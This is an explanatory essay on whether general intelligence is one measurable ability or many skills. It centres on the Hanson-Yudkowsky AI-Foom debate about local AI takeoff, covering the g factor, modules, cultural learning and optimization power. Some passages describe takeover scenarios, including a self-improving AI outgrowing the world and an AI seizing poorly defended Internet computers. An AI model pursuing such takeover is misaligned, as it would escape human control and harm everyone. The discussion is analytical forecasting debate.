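# General intelligence: one measurable quantity or many skills spread by culture?

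## What exactly is in dispute?

General intelligence is an ability that helps with many different mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have such an ability. The question became central to a dispute about AI in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how suddenly a machine could overtake humanity. Their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011 make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

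Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one small AI project improves itself so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it overtakes the rest of the world. This is much easier to believe if a single ability underlies performance on every task, because a programmer who raised that ability in a machine would also make the machine better at redesigning itself. Hanson accepted that AI might make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he could not see how one project would get so far ahead of everyone else. In his view, competence comes from many partly specialised tools that someone has to improve piece by piece. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the exchange for the same book, puts Hanson's estimate for the sudden dominance of a single hand-coded AI below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 10%.

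People who argue about general intelligence tend to mix up four claims, because each uses the word "intelligence" and sounds like the claim that intelligence is one thing.

1. The statistical claim: one number sums up how well a person does on many different mental tasks.
2. The causal claim: one property of the mind produces that number, so anyone who improves the property improves performance on everything.
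3. The formal claim: a definition can rank any two systems, whether people, animals or programs, by their intelligence.
4. The historical claim: humans outdid other species through the power of individual brains. The rival account gives the credit to knowledge that people accumulated and passed on.

The causal claim depends on the statistical one, because nothing can produce a number that doesn't exist. Apart from that, a person can accept any of the four claims and reject the rest, and several of the main figures do.

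### One number and one cause

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Among adults, height has a high positive correlation with shoe size and a correlation near zero with house number. When psychologists give a large group of people many different mental tests, the scores all correlate positively, so people who do well with vocabulary tend to do well with number puzzles too. This finding is called the "positive manifold". From these correlations a statistician can compute a common factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the correlation between the tests. The common factor in human test scores is called *g*.

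Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced *g* at the start of the twentieth century, thought it reflected a real general ability. On his theory, a pupil's mark in English is the sum of a general part that also helps in every other subject, a part specific to English, and chance. This theory combines the statistical claim with the causal one, and the two can easily seem inseparable.

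Scores on different mental tests can be correlated without a single ability producing them all, as athletic fitness illustrates. Suppose a school holds a sports day with running, swimming, jumping, throwing and rowing. Pupils who run well will tend to swim well, and the sports teacher can compute one fitness score per pupil that predicts fairly well who will be good at an event nobody has tried yet. But no pupil has a single organ of fitness, because each event draws on a different mix of heart, lungs, thighs, shoulders, balance and other traits. *General intelligence* (2018), a post on the science blog The Panda's Thumb, takes the same analogy from a paper on test scores.

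Suppose there are ten such bodily parts, whose quality varies equally among pupils and independently of one another, and each event draws equally on six of them. Any two events must share at least two parts, since there are only ten to draw on. The correlation between two events equals the number of parts they share divided by six, so every pair correlates at one third or more. The teacher therefore finds a positive manifold and a common factor, even though no part is used in every event and no two parts are correlated. The factor score is real and predictive, but there is no single part to train that would improve every event. A coach who strengthens the pupils' shoulders will improve only the events that use shoulders.

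Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and Spearman's long-standing critic, held that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and that these samples overlap.

The stability of *g* is impressive evidence for the statistical claim, but it doesn't show whether *g* is a cause or a by-product. The Panda's Thumb reports that when researchers give the same people two separate sets of tests and compute *g* from each, the two results nearly always correlate at 0.95 or higher. This rules out the worry that *g* is an accident of one set of tests. However, two sports days with enough different events would also put the pupils in nearly the same order, even in the imaginary school where ten unconnected parts determine the results. The post itself describes *g* as the brain's overall processing power, yet says that *g* is unlikely to have a specific location in the brain or to amount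 to any single neurological variable.

The causal claim can also be partly true. Heart and lungs matter for most events on the list, though not much for throwing, so a pupil whose lungs improve gets better at most of them. Perhaps some property of brains similarly affects most mental tasks. One way to look for it is to test for transfer, which happens when practising one task improves performance on others that the person did not practise. If a property behind all tasks exists and practice can raise it, practising one task should help with all the others, whereas if the mind is a collection of parts, practice should help only with tasks that use the same parts.

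Failure to find transfer between skills would be weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems. Height helps people in basketball, volleyball and the high jump, but playing basketball doesn't make anyone taller. A general mental property might be just as fixed in people, and an engineer might still be able to change it in a machine.

### Modules, architecture and content

Those who doubt the causal claim usually speak of modules. A module is a part of a brain or program that handles one kind of problem well and others poorly. For example, whatever lets people recognise a face is little help with long division. A mind made of modules can still have a general factor, because most tasks use several modules. As in the sports day example, this makes tasks overlap, so scores on them correlate. Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*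 addresses the apparent conflict between modules and a general factor. It treats *g* as the outcome of many interacting mechanisms and calls a single process behind it "highly unlikely".

Hanson reasons in the same way. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and defined intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He said that a *g* factor would appear even if the modules varied independently of one another, and that for this reason "there's no one place to improve it".

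In the 2011 debate, Hanson described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as partly about architecture versus content. Architecture is how a thinking system is organised, including how it stores what it learns, searches for answers and passes results between its parts. Content is the particular knowledge and tools it holds. Cyc, a project in which Doug Lenat's team entered an enormous number of everyday facts into a computer by hand, relied on content about as heavily as any project has. Hanson admired it, but Yudkowsky thought nearly all of its content was "fake knowledge", because a stored sentence about Paris does nothing without the machinery that lets a mind understand and use it.

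The distinction is less clean than it sounds, as Hanson admitted when he told Yudkowsky that an architecture made of a million little pieces is a kind of content. The two men then disagree about how many pieces there are and how much each one matters. Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that researchers needed about ten more insights into the nature of intelligence, each about as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and he was sure that the number was more than one and less than a thousand. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that a system able to perform well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of good modules. If Yudkowsky is right, one team might find the missing pieces and keep them to itself, but that is close to hopeless if Hanson is right, since the rest of the world will be finding pieces too.

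Neither man offered a way to count. Yudkowsky based his number on reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asking himself what was missing, and he acknowledged that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. Hanson based his on economists' knowledge that innovation in general mostly comes in small steps, though minds may not resemble locomotives and factories in this respect.

### Brains or culture

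The historical claim is about what separates humans from chimpanzees, and people today from people fifty thousand years ago, rather than about differences in test scores between individuals.

Social learning is learning by watching, copying or being taught by others. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson described it as sitting next to someone, watching what they do and trying to do the same. When each generation adds something to what it has copied, the result is cumulative culture, knowledge that has grown until no individual could have invented it alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is among the best-known advocates of the view that this process explains human success far more than individual cleverness does. Hanson said he defers to the literature on human origins, which he reads as agreeing with this view.

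Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that human brains had to change before culture could accumulate, but they disagree about the size and kind of that change. Hanson thinks a few modest improvements in observation, imitation and control of movement were enough. Yudkowsky grants that humans accumulated a great deal of content that other animals lack, but he holds that their brain architecture made this possible, and that a creature without it, such as a chimpanzee, could not do the same however much it watched. He needs the change to have been a big gain in thinking because he wants to argue that another such gain is possible in machines.

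By Hanson's account of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky expected powerful new architectural insights partly because human abilities "have a strong common IQ factor". But Yudkowsky also argued in that debate that all healthy humans share the same architecture, because natural selection in a sexually reproducing species cannot give half the population a complex piece of machinery that the other half lacks. If so, *g* summarizes differences between people with the same architecture, which may come from better and worse versions of the same parts. Drawing conclusions from those differences about what a new architecture would do requires a further argument.

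### Ranking any two systems

The formal claim doesn't require a theory of what causes intelligence. Similarly, a decathlon official can rank any two athletes using ten events and a points table, without knowing what makes them good. But the ranking depends on the choice of events, and some athletes would change places if a swim replaced the javelin.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to avoid that choice with a formula that scores a system by its average success over all the environments a computer could simulate, giving the most weight to simple ones. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject this as a definition for AI researchers to work towards, because no system with finite resources could do well across such a wide range. That seems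 right as advice about goals, but the formula could still rank two systems even if no system could reach the top score. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the definition gives no practical test, which Legg and Hutter concede. This is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use it.

Yann LeCun, one of the four authors, is a Turing Award winner and was for many years Meta's leading AI researcher. He puts the point more bluntly in public. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls human intelligence "actually quite specialized". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his later statement that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has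 to specialise to some degree, but maintained that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun is talking about what minds manage within their limits and Hassabis about what they could learn without them, so both could be right.

The table places the main figures by claim. A dash means that the person's part in the dispute lies elsewhere.

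| | One number sums up scores | One property produces it | A definition can rank any two systems | What made humans succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | Accepts | Accepts | – | – |
| Thomson | Accepts | Rejects: many overlapping processes | – | – |
| Hanson | Accepts | Rejects: many modules | Averages over tasks, offers no formula | Culture, after modest brain changes |
| Yudkowsky | Accepts, by Hanson's account | Leans towards it: a few deep insights | Offers a looser measure, the power to hit small targets among many possibilities | Brain architecture, which made culture possible |
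| Henrich | – | – | – | Culture |
| Legg and Hutter | – | – | Accept | – |
| LeCun | – | Mixed: prediction and planning are the core, but minds specialise | Rejects it as a goal for AI | – |
| Hassabis | – | Leans towards it: one architecture can learn anything computable | – | Stresses the brain |

People misread Hanson's row most often. In his reply to the argument from IQ, he accepts that human test scores share a common factor, but offers other explanations for it. People may choose partners of similar ability, so that separate talents end up in the same families. Being good at one task may make a person better at another. Or there may be what he calls "an overall brain chemistry resource parameter", some supply that every part of the brain draws on.

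That last suggestion is itself a single property behind everything, so Hanson's denial must be narrower than it first appears. He denies that high scorers have a feature of brain architecture that low scorers lack, and he rejects the hope that an engineer could find such a feature and build it into a machine. A better supply of some brain chemical would help a person with every task, much as a faster computer helps with every program. But every AI project can buy faster computers, and Hanson thinks an advantage available to all of them does not let one take over the world.

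## What does Robin Hanson argue?

An AI project can outgrow the rest of the world only if it has an advantage that everyone else can't buy, copy or find for themselves. Hanson has argued since 2008 that no such advantage is likely to exist. He made this case across blog posts, a dense passage in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and a few interviews, and some parts of the argument are much better than others.

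### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. He starts, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, from the idea that people use tools to improve other tools, and that this can form a loop. Better lathes, for example, help make better drills, which help make better lathes. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve very fast. Hanson thinks these bursts usually end quickly, and he counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

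UberTool's founders believe they have found such a set of tools. They plan to spend millions using the tools to improve one another, keep the main improvements to themselves, and enter the market only when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would convince them, as investors, that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would not be enough. He also said he would distrust founders who talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan wouldn't think that way.

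The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse seen in public, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Despite this unusually large head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

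Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. So he doubts that Engelbart lacked a few key ideas, and thinks a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference.

That failure could have other explanations, though. Yudkowsky attributed it largely to too little of what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, while an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and said he did not see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any better than human teams with tools.

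He also listed more than a dozen conditions that determine how far the best competitor in any field will pull ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, so it varies more between competitors. For example, suppose a product's quality is the number of improvements its team has found, and each team has an even chance of finding each one. If there are four improvements to find, the average team finds two, and one team in sixteen finds all four by luck. If there are ten thousand, the average team finds five thousand, and luck typically moves a team only about fifty either way, or one per cent of that average.

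The calculation assumes that all teams are equally good at finding improvements. A team with a 90% chance of finding each improvement would find about 9,000 of the 10,000, and the others could not catch up by luck. So if intelligence consists of many small pieces, a team could still get far ahead through ability, though not through luck. To rule that out, Hanson has to show that there is no general ability to find improvements, which is the question in dispute.

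Hanson's list also includes factors unrelated to what intelligence is made of. Competitors stay closer together when information leaks between them, when they share standards, and when they buy inputs from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not wipe out everyone else. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaks. According to the LessWrong page *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, Yudkowsky defended and Hanson opposed the following claim in the 2011 live debate: the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did.

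### Content before architecture

In "I Heart Cyc" (2008), Hanson sided with Lenat's Cyc project and argued that content matters more than architecture. In his view, a small team might keep a new architecture secret, but a large store of content takes years to build, and anyone who wants a better one has to do more of the same work.

Hanson also drew on his own nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in about 1994. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that he never saw a choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had found. In an earlier post, he called this the standard view of AI's "old-timers," who hold that progress takes many small innovations and that people who look for big ones mostly find the same old ideas. Arjun Panickssery has collected both posts in *Our Future*.

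That is useful testimony about the architectures people had tried by then, but weaker evidence about untried ones. Hanson left the field long before today's kind of neural network became dominant.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in an exchange that Hanson discussed in 2019. Shah argued that deep learning shows that training one system on a whole task, where possible, works better than building a system from designed parts. Richard Ngo, another critic in the exchange, argued that if many AI services need similar faculties, merging them into one system will probably be more efficient. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure, and that systems of much wider scope will need more. He said the critics' view also reminded him of Marx and Engels, who expected every industry to end up with one giant firm, and of beginning programmers,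 who overestimate how easy it is to write large software without structure.

I think two questions get tangled here, and it helps to pull them apart.

A network trained on a whole task may contain thousands of specialised parts that nobody designed. Hanson would then be right that a capable system consists of many such parts, but he would have overestimated the work needed to build it, because a single training process would have produced the parts he expected many teams to build one at a time.

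### The "betterness" comparison

Hanson next compared minds to cities. In 2010 he cited estimates that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The value comes mainly from how people have organised the place, so anyone with a deep theory of cities could build a better one on cheap land and make trillions. Nobody expects such a theory, Hanson wrote, because a city works well by getting many details right. He thinks minds are similar, with many parts that depend on one another, and that they improve best gradually.

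In "The Betterness Explosion", posted in June 2011 and also in *Our Future*, Hanson mocks the idea of a grand theory. He imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of betterness. She uses it to improve her health, her wealth, her work and the theory itself, and after a few rounds she is so much better at everything that she rules the world. This sounds silly because "betterness" is just a word for whatever we happen to want. Hanson claims that people who fear a local takeoff use "intelligence" in nearly the same way, to mean mental betterness. On his account, an intelligent person or company is one with many useful capabilities, and improving a wide range of them is generally slow and hard.

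Hanson makes one exception, for artificial restrictions. If a drug has left someone hardly able to think, removing the drug improves many abilities at once. But it is hard to know in advance which restrictions a machine is under. An AI system with too little memory, for example, might do badly at a hundred tasks for that one reason, and nobody would know the cause until somebody added memory.

A reader objected that the comparison fails because better tea and better cars share no mechanism, so a general theory of betterness is incoherent. The reader said that a mechanism supporting all kinds of intelligent behaviour is conceivable, and that improving it would improve them all. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add much power.

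This answer repeats his position without defending it. But the objector had shown only that a common mechanism is possible, which Hanson never denied. He ended the post by asking for clearer signs that a powerful theory exists before anyone takes the fear especially seriously. The comparison is fair as a request for evidence, but it can't show that the evidence won't turn up.

Another reader thought a theory might be unnecessary. Researchers with a brain-like program could add some neurons, check whether it got better at mazes, and keep the changes that worked. Hanson's attack on grand theories would not apply to this approach, although a long series of small trials is closer to his picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

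### The argument from irreducible detail

In 2014 Hanson, in *Irreducible Detail*, gave what he called the main reason for his scepticism about a local takeoff. In steps, it goes like this:

1. In thermodynamics, finance, cryptography, innovation and ecology, our best general theories imply that many important details are too costly to predict, so no cheap general theory will predict them.
2. Intelligence also depends on a mass of detail. Brains and software are smart mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general.
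3. The architecture that organises these tools mostly matters little compared with having more and better tools.
4. The tools are expensive. Among competing software firms, most ways of finding or improving one cost more than the profit they would bring.
5. So there may well be no powerful general theory of intelligence left to discover.
6. Without such a theory, the first project to make a discovery gets no overwhelming advantage, and a local takeoff is unlikely.

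The five fields in step 1 are not all hard to predict for the same reason. The entropy of a gas determines how much information it takes to specify its exact state, however clever the observer is. Share prices are hard to predict because traders act on any pattern they find, which removes it. A commenter on the post distinguished systems with a constant limit on prediction from "red queen" systems, which change in response to each new theory until they are as unpredictable as before. Codes are also red queen systems, since their designers react to codebreakers, and so are ecosystems to the extent that species adapt to one another. Innovation is an odd case, because predicting an invention in enough detail is more or less the same as making it.

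The distinction matters because a red queen limit depends on who is competing. Hanson argues that there can't be many people who can often predict the returns of particular assets. There could still be one, and a local takeoff needs only one. In the Second World War, for example, the German armed forces trusted their Enigma machines, but Allied codebreakers read the messages. The codebreakers relied on a lot of specific knowledge about the machines and the people who used them, as Hanson would expect, but one side held that knowledge and kept it secret for decades.

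A bigger problem is that the five examples concern predicting details, while a smart mind mostly needs to learn them. No general theory predicts the Hungarian word for bread, but any healthy child who grows up in Hungary learns it, and the same child would have learned Korean in Korea. The irreducible detail in Hungarian doesn't show whether the child learned it with one ability or with five hundred. Hanson's own example of ecosystems has the same problem. Nobody could have worked out a particular finch's beak from first principles, yet one simple process, natural selection, produced every beak. So a general ability to learn details could exist even if no general theory predicts them.

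Part of the argument still holds. Learning details takes time and effort however good the learner is, and natural selection took a very long time to produce the finches. A machine that learned superbly would still start out ignorant of nearly everything, and where it had to learn by experiment, it would have to wait for the results. That makes a takeoff within hours hard to believe. The need to learn details is less of an obstacle where people have already written them down.

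Hanson answers the point about learning in his review of Bostrom, where he says that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. If so, learning is also a collection of tools, and there is no general ability to worry about. But none of the five analogies supports this claim, because it is about minds and only evidence about minds could establish it.

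Step 4, on costs, covers only the improvements that firms can see. Hanson gave a more general version of the reasoning in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He said that investors look for whatever they can improve fastest and most cheaply, and keep spending on it until an extra dollar earns about the same there as anywhere else, allowing for risk. This is a good reason to doubt that obvious bargains remain, but it doesn't apply to ideas that nobody has had yet, because they have no price.

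### The fifteen points

Two years later Hanson summarized his case in fifteen points in *The Age of Em*, a passage Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The first three points are that architecture has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, that new proposals for architectures are increasingly rare, and that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. The last five concern machine biases and the economics of research, including the point that a few geniuses do not produce most of the progress.

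Points 4 to 10 are about minds. Point 4 repeats the comparison of brains with cities, economies and ecosystems. The other six are easier to follow alongside the evidence Hanson thinks his opponents rely on in expecting a powerful, undiscovered architecture.

| Evidence for an undiscovered architecture | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Humans can do many mental tasks | Humans are bad at most tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors |
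| Humans beat the other primates | The brains differ only modestly; at first the difference only sped up innovation; humans won mainly by sharing culture |
| A common factor runs through IQ scores | Many distinct modules contribute to each task, which explains the factor |
| Humans show many reasoning biases | Many of these "biases" are useful adaptations to a complicated social life |

The table includes biases because, if people reason badly, another mind could reason much better. Hanson's reply weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since a habit that helps people get on with their neighbours may still hinder them in physics.

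His reply about the range of human tasks has a similar weakness. Humans may be poor at most of the tasks one could invent, but a machine would only need to be good at the ones that bring power, such as engineering and persuasion. Humans have made a lot of progress in engineering even though their ancestors never built a bridge.

Romeo Stevens, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, complained that Hanson makes rapid, strong assertions and that the works he cites don't present nearly as strong a picture. Muehlhauser agreed, and Hanson did not answer there. The complaint is plausible, because only three of the fifteen points have their own references. The only reference among points 4 to 10 is a 2012 brain study by Adam Hampshire and colleagues on modules and the common IQ factor. Hanson refers readers to the 2013 debate book for the list as a whole, but that book mostly contains arguments by him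 and Yudkowsky. The points are best read as a summary of what he believes, and the evidence for each one still needs to be checked.

### How big are the pieces?

Hanson gave a fuller defence in 2019, when AI Impacts asked him what would change his mind. He said that in school, at work, in companies and between nations, most of the value of what people know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. So if each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will be small. As an example, he said the speed or efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. He counted AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a real jump, but one in line with seventy years of computing.

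Hanson also used citation counts as evidence. In every academic field, a few papers get many citations and most get few, but the most cited papers still account for a relatively small fraction of the total. The pattern is the same in all fields, including mathematics, where people think of progress as a handful of elegant and powerful results. Hanson took this as evidence that ideas are not very lumpy in any field. The same pattern everywhere could also mean that citations are a poor measure of lumpiness. Hanson himself allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense that citations don't capture.

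Hanson thinks many clever people expect intelligence to be simple because they picture it as the thing that the mathematician John von Neumann had and ordinary people lack. They reason that von Neumann was so far ahead, and his results so elegant, that he must have been better in about five ways rather than a hundred thousand. Hanson thinks this reflects an emotional attitude to intelligence more than any data on how people perform. He may be right about why some of his opponents believe intelligence is simple, but their belief could still be true.

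Hanson said his view would shift with evidence of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and especially of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

### From many tools to no takeoff

The last step of Hanson's argument, from the claim that intelligence is many tools to the conclusion that there will be no local takeoff, depends on how fast one project can grow compared with the rest of the world. A project that starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would have to double them about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Doing so within a month would require a doubling roughly every two days, whereas Hanson puts the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years.

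Hanson accepts that better software may make it easier to write more software. But if it helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project that made it, everyone speeds up and the project's share hardly changes. The project could keep the gains secret, but it would then give up the revenue it could have earned by selling them and used to grow. In his review of Bostrom, Hanson compares the idea of one project pulling ahead this way to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron, and who might then imagine a blacksmith forging an industry of his own. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

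He made a similar point to Hanania about companies. Any ordinary corporation is more capable than any individual and can improve itself, yet none has taken over the world. In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson argues that all software shares whatever advantages digital minds have over human ones, so these advantages give no single project a lead. This addresses the objection that the owner of an AI could copy it overnight, while a company can't copy its best engineer.

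This is a strong case against a takeoff in which one project gets better at everything faster than the rest of the world. It doesn't rule out other routes, some of which Hanson has named. He could see a plausible story of sudden gains from emulated human brains, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. In a 2017 post, also in *Our Future*, he added that an AI system might reach a size at which a threshold or an economy of scale gives it abilities out of proportion to its resources, which wouldn't require a grand theory.

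Hanson thinks the modest brain changes that let culture accumulate crossed a threshold of this kind, so by his own account small improvements once gave a single species control of the planet. He expects more equal results in future mainly because information now leaks easily, whereas the apes could not copy what humans were doing. If that is the reason, his forecast depends on how well AI companies can keep secrets as well as on what intelligence is made of.

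In the 2017 post, Hanson says that a system could take over by becoming vastly better than everyone else at one key task, which might be innovation or stealing resources. Innovating across the whole economy plausibly takes thousands of good modules, but breaking into other people's computers may take far fewer. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might seize the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replies that the rest of the world would meanwhile be using its own AIs to protect itself.

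## What is the case for an ability that carries across tasks?

Hanson's argument fails if a mind can have a general ability to find improvements, and Yudkowsky thinks such an ability exists. He begins with a way to measure what a mind achieves, regardless of what the mind is made of.

### Small targets in large spaces

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost any other arrangement of those atoms would not be a vehicle, so engineers who design a working car have found one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. Yudkowsky calls the power to do this "optimization power". Natural selection has it too, since it produced rabbits, although nobody planned them.

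To measure an optimizer's power, you need a list of the possible outcomes, ranked by how much the optimizer prefers them. If n of the N possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well is n/N. The power in bits is log₂(N/n), which is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach that chance.

Suppose an engineer has 1,024 bridge designs, each equally likely to be picked at random, and only one will stand up. Finding that one takes 10 bits of optimization, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. If 32 of the designs would stand up equally well, finding one of them takes only 5 bits. Twenty bits are enough to hit a target that a random draw would hit about once in a million tries. Outcomes short of the best can also count. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight outcomes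 counts as 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing optimization power, in bits, by the resources used. Suppose two engineers each find the best of 1,024 bridge designs, which scores 10 bits. One builds a model of every design and loads it until it breaks, which takes 1,024 tests. The other finds a way to rule out half the remaining designs with each test, and so counts as more intelligent because she finishes after ten. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needs vastly more time and material than human engineers do.

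The full definition of intelligence in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires the ability to work in many domains. Keenan (2008) illustrates this with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither can do the other's job, but a human who watches a beaver can see how to build a dam.

A person who builds both good dams and good hives would score the same number of bits whether they used one skill or two. So Yudkowsky has defined what a general ability would achieve, but he still has to argue that a single ability achieves it.

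Hanson raised a different doubt in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, asking what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Dividing by resources helps, because a billionaire who gets a house on a cliff has paid a lot for it. But people also rely on knowledge they got from others, which is much harder to count. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that someone with the same genes could hit radically different targets depending on whether they grew up in the early 1900s or today. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote about optimization processes rather than optimizers, and that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science".

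Yudkowsky concedes a lot to Hanson in that reply. If most of the bits behind a power plant come from the economy and the history of science, the plant is poor evidence about the brains of its engineers. To show that the brains matter most, Yudkowsky would have to subtract what the engineers inherited, and he offers no way to do it.

The number of bits also depends on which possibilities you count. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what counts as a random try. If any trained engineer would reject 960 of the 1,024 bridges at a glance, you could fairly start from the other 64, and finding the good one would take 6 bits instead of 10. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate.

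Hanson (2013), in *Foom Debate, Again*, argued more broadly that people should rely on concepts that a large community of researchers had already found useful on related problems. For questions about growth, those are the concepts of economics. Yudkowsky thought this was a strong point, but he answered that economists have tested their models only on humans, whose brains never get bigger or faster in those models. He asked whether history would have gone the same way if researchers had themselves been running on the latest computer chips for the last fifty years.

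Hanson's complaint is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on optimization power. It is a weaker argument about whether minds have a general ability, because growth economics wasn't designed to answer that question either.

### Improving the thinker

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting one improvement to help with everything is that he pictures the mind as a stack of levels. Sotala's summary lists five, starting with the deepest:

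1. The process that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection, and for an AI it is the programmers, at least at first.
2. Cognition, the work of the brain's circuits. People see a face without knowing how their brain does it.
3. Knowledge about how to discover things, such as the scientific method.
4. Knowledge about the world, such as how gravity works.
5. Particular problems, such as building a bridge.

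A better theory of gravity helps people design both bridges and rockets. A better research method helps them study gravity, chemistry and medicine. A better brain would help them find better research methods, and so it would help with everything else. Humans have been improving their methods and knowledge for centuries, but they have never been able to see and rewrite their own neural circuits.

An AI might be able to improve its own cognition by solving a particular problem. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, which is a particular problem, like designing a bridge. If the AI uses the old way in its own thinking, it can switch to the new one. It then has a better memory for tackling the next problem, which may be how to improve another part of itself.

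Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who puts £100 into a bond at 10% and spends the interest will have received £500 after fifty years and will still have the £100. If she reinvests the interest at the same rate, she will have about £11,700. He thinks past trends are a poor guide to a process that feeds back into itself, though he doesn't think anyone can calculate an AI's growth from an equation like this.

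How much it helps to improve one part of the mind depends on how much of the mind's performance that part accounts for. Yudkowsky illustrated this with numbers when he explained Engelbart's failure. If a part accounts for 5% of performance, making it 50% better raises the whole by 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the part accounts for half, the same improvement raises the whole by 25%. He put Engelbart's tools at the low end.

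The same arithmetic supports Hanson's view. Suppose cognition consists of a thousand modules, each accounting for a thousandth of performance. Making one of them 50% better raises overall performance by 0.05%. Grouping the modules under "cognition" on one level of a diagram doesn't make them easier to improve together. Faster hardware would speed up all thousand, but every project can buy it, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on a change in how a mind thinks that has the same broad effect.

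He thinks the scientific method is a higher-level example from history, a master trick for learning faster. Hanson disagrees, saying that scientific thinking appeared in many times and places and wasn't particularly useful by itself. He guesses that industry took off when networks of specialists formed, which required a large enough economy. Hanson may be right about industry, but even a very general method can be of little use to someone without instruments or colleagues.

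Hanson also considered a run of twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, just enough to let it find the next one. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective. In Sotala's summary, even that isn't enough for one AI to take over the world. Hanson asked what evidence there was that so many powerful insights would come close together, since he had seen nothing like it in AI research.

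The real programs that Yudkowsky discussed don't help his case much. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but then can't improve itself further. Eurisko, an AI system that Lenat built before Cyc, had rules of thumb that could rewrite other rules of thumb. It changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes", but after a while it found no more useful changes.

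Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because only a narrow range of speeds would look like gradual progress to humans. Both of his real cases flatlined. He said Eurisko failed because simple rules were making the changes, with nothing like human intelligence to start from. That is plausible, but it leaves him without a real example of an AI that blew up.

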